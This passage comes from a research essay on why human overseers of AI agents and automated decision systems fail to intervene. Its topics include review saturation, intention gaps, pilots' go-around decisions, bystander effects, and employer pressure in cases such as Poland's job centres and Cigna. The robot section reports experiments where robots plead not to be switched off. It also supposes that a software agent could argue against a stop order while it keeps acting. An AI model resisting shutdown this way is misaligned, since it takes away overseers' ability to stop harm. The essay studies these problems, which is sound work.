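The drivers who crashed on the test track wouldn't have had this protection, because the regulation doesn't cover cars that rely on the driver to supervise. Those fall under a separate United Nations rule, Regulation 171. Like those drivers, a person supervising an AI agent usually has to recognise for themselves that something has gone wrong.

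### Agents that act faster than people read

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems in which several AI agents interact. It also cites a finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. The framework does not measure how often oversight saturates.

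Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds and describes each one in 40 words. An overseer who reads four words a second needs ten seconds to read each description, even without stopping to think. After an hour, they will be reading about something the agent did half an hour ago. Concentrating harder wouldn't help, because they would fall further behind every minute even with perfect attention.

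A reviewer who is fast enough on average can also fall behind, because actions come in bursts. If actions arrive at random and each takes *s* seconds to review, queueing theory gives the average time that an action waits before the reviewer starts on it:

average wait = *s* × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With ten-second reviews, the wait is five seconds for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 45 seconds at 90%, and about four minutes at 98%. An employer whose quota keeps reviewers constantly busy has therefore made it very unlikely that they will catch anything quickly.

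How much the delay matters depends on what the agent is doing. If it is sending a confidential file to a stranger, the overseer has to stop it before the file goes out, and may see no sign of danger until then. If it is working through a folder deleting five files a second, the loss grows with the delay. An overseer who stops it after three seconds loses 15 files, and one who takes three minutes, about as long as Summer Yue spent typing orders to her email agent, loses 900. If deleted files stay in a recycling bin for 30 days, the overseer has 30 days to notice, so slow human review is adequate for that kind of mistake.

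Requiring approval also gives the overseer more time to act, because the agent has to wait. But if the agent asks about everything, the overseer has just as much to read and can keep up only by slowing the agent down or by approving things unread. So a person who seems to be approving carelessly may have been given more to read than anyone could get through.

### Does time pressure remove self-control?

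Sterz and colleagues link time pressure to epistemic access and causal power but not to self-control, and most of the cases so far fit that view. Someone who has stopped following what the system is doing takes especially long to understand the situation. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers need time to regain awareness of the situation, and a sudden failure may not leave them enough.

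Deciding also takes time. Suppose the robot is carrying a heavy part. If the employee stops it, the part will fall near one worker, but if they don't, the arm may hit another. The employee understands this immediately and has a finger on the button, but needs three seconds to choose and has only one. Self-control requires being able to decide in the actual situation, including its one-second limit. Time pressure therefore seems to have taken away this employee's self-control, although they still have enough causal power to stop the robot.

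Sterz and colleagues could reply that an employee who hasn't worked out which action is better lacks knowledge. That reply is convincing when the employee is unsure about facts, such as where the part will land, but less so when the employee knows what each action would do and has to choose whom to put at risk.

The driving studies suggest that paralysis is the exception. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers took over in 2.25 seconds on average in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones, so urgency generally seems to speed people up. Drivers took about half a second longer when there was other traffic, presumably because they had to check it before choosing what to do. But almost all of these studies used simulators, where nobody could get hurt, and they left out anyone who didn't respond, so they would have missed most cases of paralysis.

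An overseer can act quickly without being in control. Zhang and colleagues note that in some studies, drivers given little time to respond reacted fast but dangerously, for example by braking or steering violently. Sterz and colleagues say that self-control includes directing one's actions purposefully, and a driver who wrenches the wheel and leaves the road has arguably failed to do that. The driver may also just lack practice at emergency steering.

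Someone who has settled in advance what to do needs less time to decide in the moment. The employee who hits the stop button by reflex may have decided months earlier to stop the robot whenever its arm came near a person. This would help explain how a movement that takes a fraction of a second can carry out a decision. Deciding in advance works only for dangers the employee foresaw, and only if their plan was right.

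## Why do people who have decided to intervene sometimes not do it?

An overseer can know what to do, have the authority and time to do it, and still not press the stop button. They may have decided to press it but been unable to bring themselves to, which is a failure of follow-through. They may also have changed their mind, or never fully decided. Researchers have plenty of evidence that people don't intervene when they should, but much less evidence that those people had decided to intervene.

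### The gap between intention and behaviour

Psychologists have mostly studied this problem with health habits such as exercise and diet. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly chosen group received a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something. According to *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), the treatments strengthened intentions by *d* = 0.66 on average but changed behaviour by only *d* = 0.36, where *d* is again the difference between group averages in standard deviations. A random treated person would therefore have a stronger intention than a random untreated person about 68% of the time, but would outdo them in behaviour only about 60% of the time. The effect on behaviour was a little over half the effect on intentions, compared with a third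 in a 2012 analysis of exercise experiments (0.15 against 0.45) and nearly two-thirds in a 2016 analysis of exercise and diet (0.41 against 0.64).

Other researchers have estimated the share of people who intend to exercise but don't, which none of these figures measures. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that put it at 46%, and *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports a later estimate of 47.6%. *From Intention to Enactment*, a survey of 1,670 students, found 35%, but it compared students' intentions with how active they already were, so some of those counted as failing to act may have only just decided to start.

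Many of the others may have changed their minds. Jekauc and colleagues object that this research treats an intention as fixed, although people's intentions vary a lot from day to day. In one study they cite, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to exercise was within the same person, not between people. The research counts someone who intends on Monday to go running but drops the idea by Thursday as failing to follow through.

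*Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of about 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing it. Conner and Norman describe a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions changed. Changes of mind probably account for much of the gap between intention and behaviour, but not all of it, since even a correlation of 0.60 leaves 64% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

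An employee who decides to press a stop button has seconds rather than weeks to reconsider, so a failure rate of 46% would be far too pessimistic in that case. The exercise figures are a better guide to how often a programmer will fail after deciding in the morning to read every request from an AI agent. Like someone who plans to exercise, the programmer has to keep to the decision through many dull repetitions, while also wanting to get the work done. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour less well when the behaviour is difficult, and often when it conflicts with other goals.

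### Aborted landings

Airline pilots work under written rules about when to abandon a landing. By a set height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft should be on the right path at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps in position. If it isn't, the approach is *unstable* and the crew should *go around*, which means climbing away and trying again.

Airline crews rarely abandon an unstable landing approach, even though the rule is to do so. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, cites studies in which 3.5 to 4% of approaches were unstable and crews continued 95 to 97% of those to a landing. These rates are at least nine years old. Crews can do better, since a couple of airlines said that theirs followed the rule almost every time.

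Most of these landings end safely, but a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway concluded that going around would have prevented 83% of them. Going around also has risks. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

To find out why pilots continue unstable approaches, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent one. If a pilot had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years, the researchers chose at random which of the two the pilot would describe. This makes it less likely that differences in the answers reflect differences between cautious and bold pilots.

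| Average answer | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confidence in being able to go around (out of 6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Influence of pressure from peers (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of reluctance to handle a go-around (out of 4) | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| "Should not have made the decision we did" (out of 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

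Pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed most, by far, in how dangerous the approach seemed when they made the decision. Pressure from peers and reluctance to deal with a go-around affected those who landed slightly more, but pilots rated both as weak influences. Fatigue made no measurable difference. The pilots answered from memory, up to several years later, and those who had landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it felt at the time.

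Many pilots also thought the rules were too strict. Asked for their own standards for going around, they said they could still correct their speed and rate of descent at about 500 feet. A pilot who lands because he thinks the rule is wrong has decided to break it, so the landing isn't a failure to carry out a decision to go around.

### Plan continuation bias

*Plan continuation bias* is the tendency to continue with a plan after circumstances have changed enough to require a new one. Pilots call it "press-on-itis". A Flight Safety Foundation task force identified it in 42% of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents. However, its analysts knew how each flight had ended, which makes a bad decision easier to see.

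A crew has to make a new decision to go around (abandon the landing and climb away), but not to continue. The evidence against landing also tends to arrive in small pieces. The aircraft is slightly too high, then slightly too fast, and each problem looks correctable on its own. As the runway gets closer, the crew gets busier and has less attention left to consider whether to land at all. A programmer could face the same situation when an AI agent is 90% of the way through moving a database and starts to produce odd errors.

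The survey didn't directly measure how many of the pilots who landed had decided to go around, but some of its results provide indirect evidence. Among pilots who had experienced both outcomes and described a landing, 59% said that they personally had decided to continue, and only 46% said that the crew had discussed going around. Among all those who described landing from an unstable approach, just 13% recalled anyone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 56% of those who did go around. In some of the landings described by that 13%, the captain may have overruled a first officer who wanted to go around, in which case the first officer lacked authority rather than self-control.

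So most of these pilots had probably never decided to go around, and the 95 to 97% mainly measures how often crews judge that they can land. But a pilot could also resolve to go around if the aircraft isn't stable at 500 feet, find that it isn't, and decide to wait until 300 feet. That pilot has changed a decision for no good reason, which Richard Holton calls weakness of will. The pilots' regret doesn't show how common this was, because people can regret a decision that seemed right to them at the time.

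### A robot that asks to stay on

In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had people play a game with a talking robot and then told them to switch it off, which would erase its memory and personality. The robot begged them not to. Everyone switched it off in the end, but according to IEEE Spectrum, they hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither.

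Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested how a robot's objection to being switched off affects whether people do it. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. The robot chatted and joked with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. The experimenter then told each participant over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of the participants, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark.

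In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 13 of 43 people left a robot on when it objected to being switched off, compared with 1 of 42 when it was silent. Those who tried to switch it off took an average of 10.0 seconds to make their first attempt after an objection, and 4.7 seconds otherwise. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a robot that had been businesslike until then pleaded with them. The researchers suggest that people needed time to make sense of the contradiction.

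Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two hoped it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Some gave more than one reason. These are mostly reasons for deciding to leave it on. The experimenter had let them choose whether to switch it off, so they may never have intended to.

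*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) came closer to testing follow-through. The researchers told 106 students at the outset to switch a robot off after finishing a task with it. The robot protested as they started to do so, and 33% left it on. The share was about the same whether they had supervised the robot, worked with it as an equal or only talked with it. *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024) reports that the students' average pause ranged from 8.8 to 45.2 seconds, depending on their role and on what they eventually did.

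These students had probably decided to switch the robot off and begun to do it, so some of them may have failed to follow through. Those who felt more discomfort and tension were more likely to leave the robot on. They could have wanted to obey the instruction but been unable to face doing it, or they could have reconsidered because of the robot's plea, found the conflict unpleasant, and sided with the robot. As far as they knew, leaving it on would do no harm. Far fewer might have left it on if it had been about to injure someone.

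Hesitation can matter even when people do switch a robot off. An extra five seconds did no harm in these laboratories, but it would be too long for an employee who has 1.5 seconds to stop a robot arm. Failed attempts also caused delay. Of the 71 people in the 2018 experiment who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help, although the experimenter had shown them the button beforehand.

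Even a robot that doesn't plead can affect the person who switches it off. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 40 students sorted screws beside an industrial robot arm that seemed to watch them, then switched it off at the researcher's request. For half of them, the arm collapsed as its motors cut out, and 17 of those 20 described it in terms such as "dying". For the other half, it folded up slowly, and 17 of 20 used neutral terms such as going to sleep. The study reports no refusals. The students formed these impressions after pressing the switch, so the impressions can't have delayed them, though they might make someone more reluctant the next time.

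All of these experiments used physical robots, and there seems to be no comparable experiment with a software agent. A software agent could respond to a stop order with an argument instead of a plea, such as a warning that stopping now would corrupt the user's files. The overseer may be sensible to pause and consider the warning, because it could be true, but the pause gives the agent more time to do damage if it keeps running.

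### Regret and false alarms

People often expect to feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about the same harm from doing nothing. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who had each missed out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to switch. Of the people they asked, 92% thought the one who had switched would feel more regret. *Omission bias* is the related tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. For example, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1990 that many people were reluctant to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill, even when it would cause fewer deaths than the disease. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later argued that flaws in the questions had exaggerated this bias.

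A little algebra shows what omission bias could do to an overseer. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if the overseer lets a harmful action through, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping has the lower expected cost when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should intervene whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. An overseer who gives double weight to harm from their own actions will wait until it is above 2/11, or about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, they do nothing because the bias has changed their decision, not because they failed to carry it out. Fear of blame might also stop someone who has already decided to press the button, but studies of choices made on paper can't detect that.

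Inaction doesn't always feel safer. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in 2002 that when a football team had already lost a match, people expected the coach to regret a second defeat more if he had left the team unchanged. Similarly, the pilots who landed from an unstable approach regretted it far more than those who went around, even though most of them described their landing as fairly normal. Anticipating such regret might help people act, since Conner and Norman report that intentions predict behaviour better among people who expect to regret not acting.

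The same formula covers fear of a false alarm, because embarrassment and annoyed colleagues add to C. The fear can be reasonable, especially where managers discourage overrides, but it doesn't explain the pilots' behaviour very well. At most 7% of any group in the survey said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50% said it reprimanded them for continuing an unstable approach.

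### Deferring to an expert

An overseer may decide that a system is wrong, then wonder whether its answer reflects information they lack. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and the overseer 80%, their errors are independent, and each case has two possible answers. Only the system is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and only the overseer is right in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. So when they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time. An overseer who defers to the system has therefore usually changed their decision for a good reason, though they should still object if letting an error through would be much worse than a needless override.

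People sometimes give way to machines. Őrsi and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants often changed their answers in a memory and attention task after a robot suggested different ones. The robot was more persuasive as an equal than as a superior with the power to punish them.

People can like a machine's advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants in a £97 lottery said how they would split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity, discussed the choice with ChatGPT or another person, and then made a final decision that would count if they won. A control group decided without advice. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the human's changed what they did. Splitting a prize with a charity has no correct answer, so they had little reason to defer to an expert.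 A radiologist might still defer to a diagnostic tool.

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are a closer example of people failing to act on their own judgement. People heard several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and repeated it about a third of the time. Some said afterwards that they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. An overseer would be in the same position if they approved an action they believed to be wrong because everyone else trusted the system.

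### Waiting for a colleague

In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard another participant, actually a recording, seem to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

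If real listeners had behaved this way independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them went for help would have been:

- one listener: 85%
- two listeners: 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86%
- five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

The extra listeners would have added practically nothing. A second overseer could add just as little if each overseer expects the other to press the button.

Darley and Latané concluded that the students who stayed put during the seizure hadn't decided to ignore it but were still torn over whether to respond. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of self-control in making a decision rather than in carrying it out. Another of Darley and Latané's experiments points to a failure of judgement. When smoke came into a waiting room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those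 sitting with two people who ignored it. Most of those who stayed had persuaded themselves that the smoke wasn't dangerous.

Later research suggests that the bystander effect is real but depends on the situation. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found a moderate effect, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues reported on security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. Unlike the students at their intercoms, those bystanders could see whether anyone else was already helping. Overseers who watch the same system from separate screens are probably more like the students.

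## How do employers make it hard for overseers to act on their judgement?

An overseer who is sure that a system is wrong, and has no colleague to wait for, may still accept its output because overriding it means filling in a form or annoying a manager. Such overseers often have full formal authority to intervene. Poland's job centres are an unusually well-documented example.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

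In 2014 Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to how employable they seemed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the system in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as the person's age and education, came from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and matched each reply to a list of answers that the client couldn't see. About a third of clients ended up in the third profile, and job centres had no support to offer most of them. Clients couldn't appeal, so they depended on the counsellor's power to change the profile.

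Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. They could accept the computer's choice without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it registered every change.

Counsellors already had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. One understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which takes at least seven hours. In December 2014 interviews averaged 5.2 minutes nationally, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

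The EDPS adds that counsellors had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The ministry's training material did allow counsellors to change a profile if a client's attitude seemed not to match the client's answers, but this presented overrides as a way to correct for dishonest clients rather than faulty software. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds.

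### What a low override rate can show

A rate of 0.58% proves little by itself, as does the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users. The software may have been right about most people, with nothing holding the counsellors back. The same problem affects the figures for VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have trusted it for good reason, or they may have stopped thinking for themselves.

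In Poland, there is better evidence of constraint than the override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that job centre staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. They attribute this partly to policy and to how the job centres were run.

The same research also shows that the rate understates how much discretion counsellors used, because some ways of changing the outcome didn't count as overrides. Counsellors could influence the profile before the software produced it, by rephrasing a question or choosing which listed answer fitted best. For example, the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work had 22 options but didn't include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another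 strategy was to make sure that a homeless client ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

To measure constraint, researchers could give a random sample of cases to independent reviewers who have plenty of time and can't see the software's choice. If these reviewers disagreed with the software in 10% of cases and counsellors changed only 0.58%, the counsellors corrected at most about 6% of the disputed profiles. They may have missed the other errors, or noticed them and left them alone. Letting a randomly chosen group of counsellors change profiles without a written justification would help show which. If they immediately began changing many more, they had probably been noticing errors all along.

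### How many minutes does a case get?

Caseload and paperwork do more damage together than either does alone. Suppose a reviewer has 390 minutes a day for cases, needs five minutes to read each one properly, and spends another 15 minutes on the form whenever they override the system. The number of overrides they have time for is

(390 − 5 × number of cases) / 15

These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the time runs out.

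| Cases per day | Minutes available per case | Minutes left after reading every case | Overrides the reviewer has time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.8 | 190 | 12 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 90 | 6 |
| 72 | 5.4 | 30 | 2 |
| 78 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the caseload by a fifth, from 60 to 72, cuts the number of overrides the reviewer has time for by two-thirds. If the system gets 10% of those 72 cases wrong, the reviewer can correct two of about seven errors without working late or skimming. A manager who looked only at the average time per case would see 5.4 minutes available for a five-minute task and conclude that the reviewer had enough time.

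### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Employers can let review time shrink to almost nothing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system let them deny claims without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds, according to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

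At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Giving each claim one minute would have taken 5,000 hours, or about two months' work for 15 full-time doctors. If the reported figure is right, the doctors can't have been judging individual cases, however conscientious they were.

Cigna disputes this account. It told reporters that PxDx is a simple process for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, that it runs only after patients have received care, and that it is not powered by AI or an algorithm (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025).

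Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that its doctors used an algorithm to deny thousands of claims en masse without meaningful medical review. Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss the case in March 2025 and denied the rest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The insurance plan required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton).

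That ruling is about what the plan's wording means. When judges consider a motion to dismiss, they generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims. He also held that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to bring this complaint, because Cigna had submitted evidence that PxDx never processed their claims.

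The case was still going in late August 2026. Georgetown Law's list of the filings, *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*, includes an "order of dismissal" from that month, but the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed the day before the order, concerns only one plaintiff, and two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides proposed that written arguments over whether the case can go ahead as a class action should finish in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

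### Targets at naviHealth

An employer can also give overseers time to think but punish them for departing too far from the AI's output. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, managed the care of older patients who needed rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and had narrowed this to 1% in 2023. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

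Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and the target applies to all of them together. The total is 400 days, so a 3% margin lets her add 12 days and a 1% margin only four. If one patient has a bad fall and needs an extra week, under the 1% margin she has to cut other patients' stays short or miss the target, even though she has full authority over each case.

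STAT relied on internal documents and former employees. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool as a guide, not to decide coverage. The families of two patients who died sued in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode doctors' decisions (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). A judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents.

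On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). These steps were procedural, and the court had then made no finding on whether the targets led staff to cut off care that patients needed.

### Nurses who needed permission

Hospitals use software to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. In June 2023 Lisa Bannon of the *Wall Street Journal* described an alert that Melissa Beebe, an experienced cancer nurse in California, received about a patient with leukaemia. Beebe thought the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can cause a blood count that looks like a sign of infection. Hospital rules required a blood test unless a doctor approved an exception, and she risked discipline if she overrode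 the alert and was wrong. She drew the blood, although this exposed the patient to a small risk of infection, and the alert proved false.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a similar alert. The protocol called for a large dose of fluids, but Hart noticed that the patient was on dialysis, which makes so much fluid dangerous. When he objected, his supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

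Both accounts come from the nurses themselves, and Beebe represented a nurses' union at her hospital, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. They do show how needing permission adds steps to an intervention. If a nurse can reach a doctor in time in 80% of cases, and the doctor then agrees with 90% of correct objections, only 72% of correct objections succeed. Hart evidently had the self-control to object once he decided to, but he lacked the authority to act on his own.

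### Self-control, power or intentions?

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) points out in *How Context Matters* that earlier research on why people rely too much on automated decisions focused on the limits of human thinking. The Polish, insurance and hospital cases suggest that employers create much of the problem, in at least five ways. These weaken different conditions of effective oversight, as Sterz and colleagues define them.

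| Pressure | What it does | Condition it mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy caseload | Leaves too little time to understand a case | Epistemic access |
| Extra paperwork for disagreeing | Makes an override slower than agreement | Fitting intentions, or causal power if there is no time left for the form |
| Performance targets | Reward speed or agreement with the system | Fitting intentions |
| Permission chain | Lets someone else block the override | Causal power |
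| Penalty for a wrong override | Makes disagreement personally risky | Fitting intentions if mild, self-control if severe |

The details can change which row a case belongs in. For example, a counsellor had no causal power if a Polish manager reversed every change they made, but still had it if the manager only complained about changes. A penalty is especially distorting when it applies to only one kind of mistake. If an employer punishes wrong overrides but never wrong approvals, an employee who cares only about their own record should always agree with the system, even when they are 95% sure it's wrong.

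Sterz and colleagues list role conflicts as a problem only for fitting intentions. They imagine a personnel manager who must check an AI hiring tool for unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable, the two duties conflict. The manager can still carry out whichever course they choose, so self-control isn't the problem, but the second duty gives them a reason to want something other than reducing the risk.

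The EDPS applies the same reasoning to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax and welfare records and sent people demands for repayment. Many employees processed the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS says that these employees in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but that their intentions had shifted towards meeting the targets. It also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with advice from an AI system. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Employees may pick up what their employer wants even when nobody sets a target.

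Coercion more plausibly deprives overseers of self-control than incentives do. Sterz and colleagues don't discuss coercion, but they require overseers to be free in their actions "in a relevant sense". In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether the proposal makes someone worse or better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose an employer offers a case manager a bonus for matching an algorithm's prediction, and she sends a patient home early to earn it. She has put the bonus ahead of the patient and carried out that decision with full self-control. Now suppose the employer threatens to fire another case manager if she lets the patient stay, and she would lose her sick child's health insurance along with her job. She may want to protect the patient as much as ever, but her employer has made it almost impossible for her to do so.

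Harry Frankfurt argued in 1973 that a threat takes away someone's responsibility only if they are unable to resist the desire to avoid the penalty. Most people can bear a reprimand. Read literally, the definition of self-control would count even Beebe as having it, since she could have refused to draw the blood and accepted the consequences. It makes more sense to treat self-control as a matter of degree. A mild threat works much like a bonus, while few people could be expected to defy a severe one. How far that excuses the overseer is a separate question.

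### The case for limiting discretion

People often override systems that are right, which gives employers a serious reason to restrict overrides. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies call for.

Studies of real decisions support this. In 2023 Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When judges did so, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who more often hired against a job test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

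Overrides can also be biased. In a 2019 study of Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges rejected a lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk score. The Polish counsellors also used discretion when they steered homeless people into the third profile, and those clients lost access to most support.

None of this justifies an unmanageable caseload or a long form, because these block good overrides along with bad ones. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but also changes 60 correct decisions to wrong ones, so there are 20 more errors than with no review. Paperwork that halves both kinds of override still leaves 10 more errors than with no review. Suppose instead that a second person has to approve each override, and accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The pair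 corrects 36 errors and adds 12, which leaves 24 fewer errors than with no review. The numbers are invented, and the example treats all errors as equally serious, but it shows why it matters whether a restriction blocks mostly bad overrides or blocks good and bad ones equally.

A permission chain could therefore improve oversight, provided the person who gives permission is available and listens. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported on an American child-abuse hotline where workers used a tool that scored the risk to each child. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

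## Who is responsible when an overseer does not act?

If a hospital disciplines nurses for wrongly overriding alerts, and a patient is harmed because a nurse obeyed a false one, most people would put much of the blame on the hospital. Blame is harder to assign when an overseer was free to intervene but was asleep, distracted or unable to decide. To determine who is responsible in these cases, Sterz and colleagues use the conditions by which they define effective oversight.

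### Effectiveness as responsibility plus intentions

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. Adding fitting intentions gives their definition of effectiveness:

effective overseer = morally responsible overseer + fitting intentions

People are responsible for the good they do as well as the harm, so calling an overseer "responsible" here doesn't mean they are to blame. An overseer can be fully responsible and still ineffective. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses them to increase the risk.

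Under the definition, anyone who lacked self-control isn't responsible for failing to act. For example, an employee who has a seizure just as a factory robot swings at a colleague isn't responsible for failing to press the stop button. Similarly, any overseer who means well but isn't effective must lack one of the three conditions for responsibility, so they aren't responsible for the failure. A company that gives a conscientious person an impossible job therefore can't make that person responsible for the result.

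The *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) may be responsible instead of the overseer. Sterz and colleagues also hold both responsible if both had power, knowledge and self-control. If neither had all three, nobody is responsible, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers couldn't predict. Sterz and colleagues add that their definition of responsibility isn't a blueprint for the law, which defines it differently in different fields.

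### Losing control by choice

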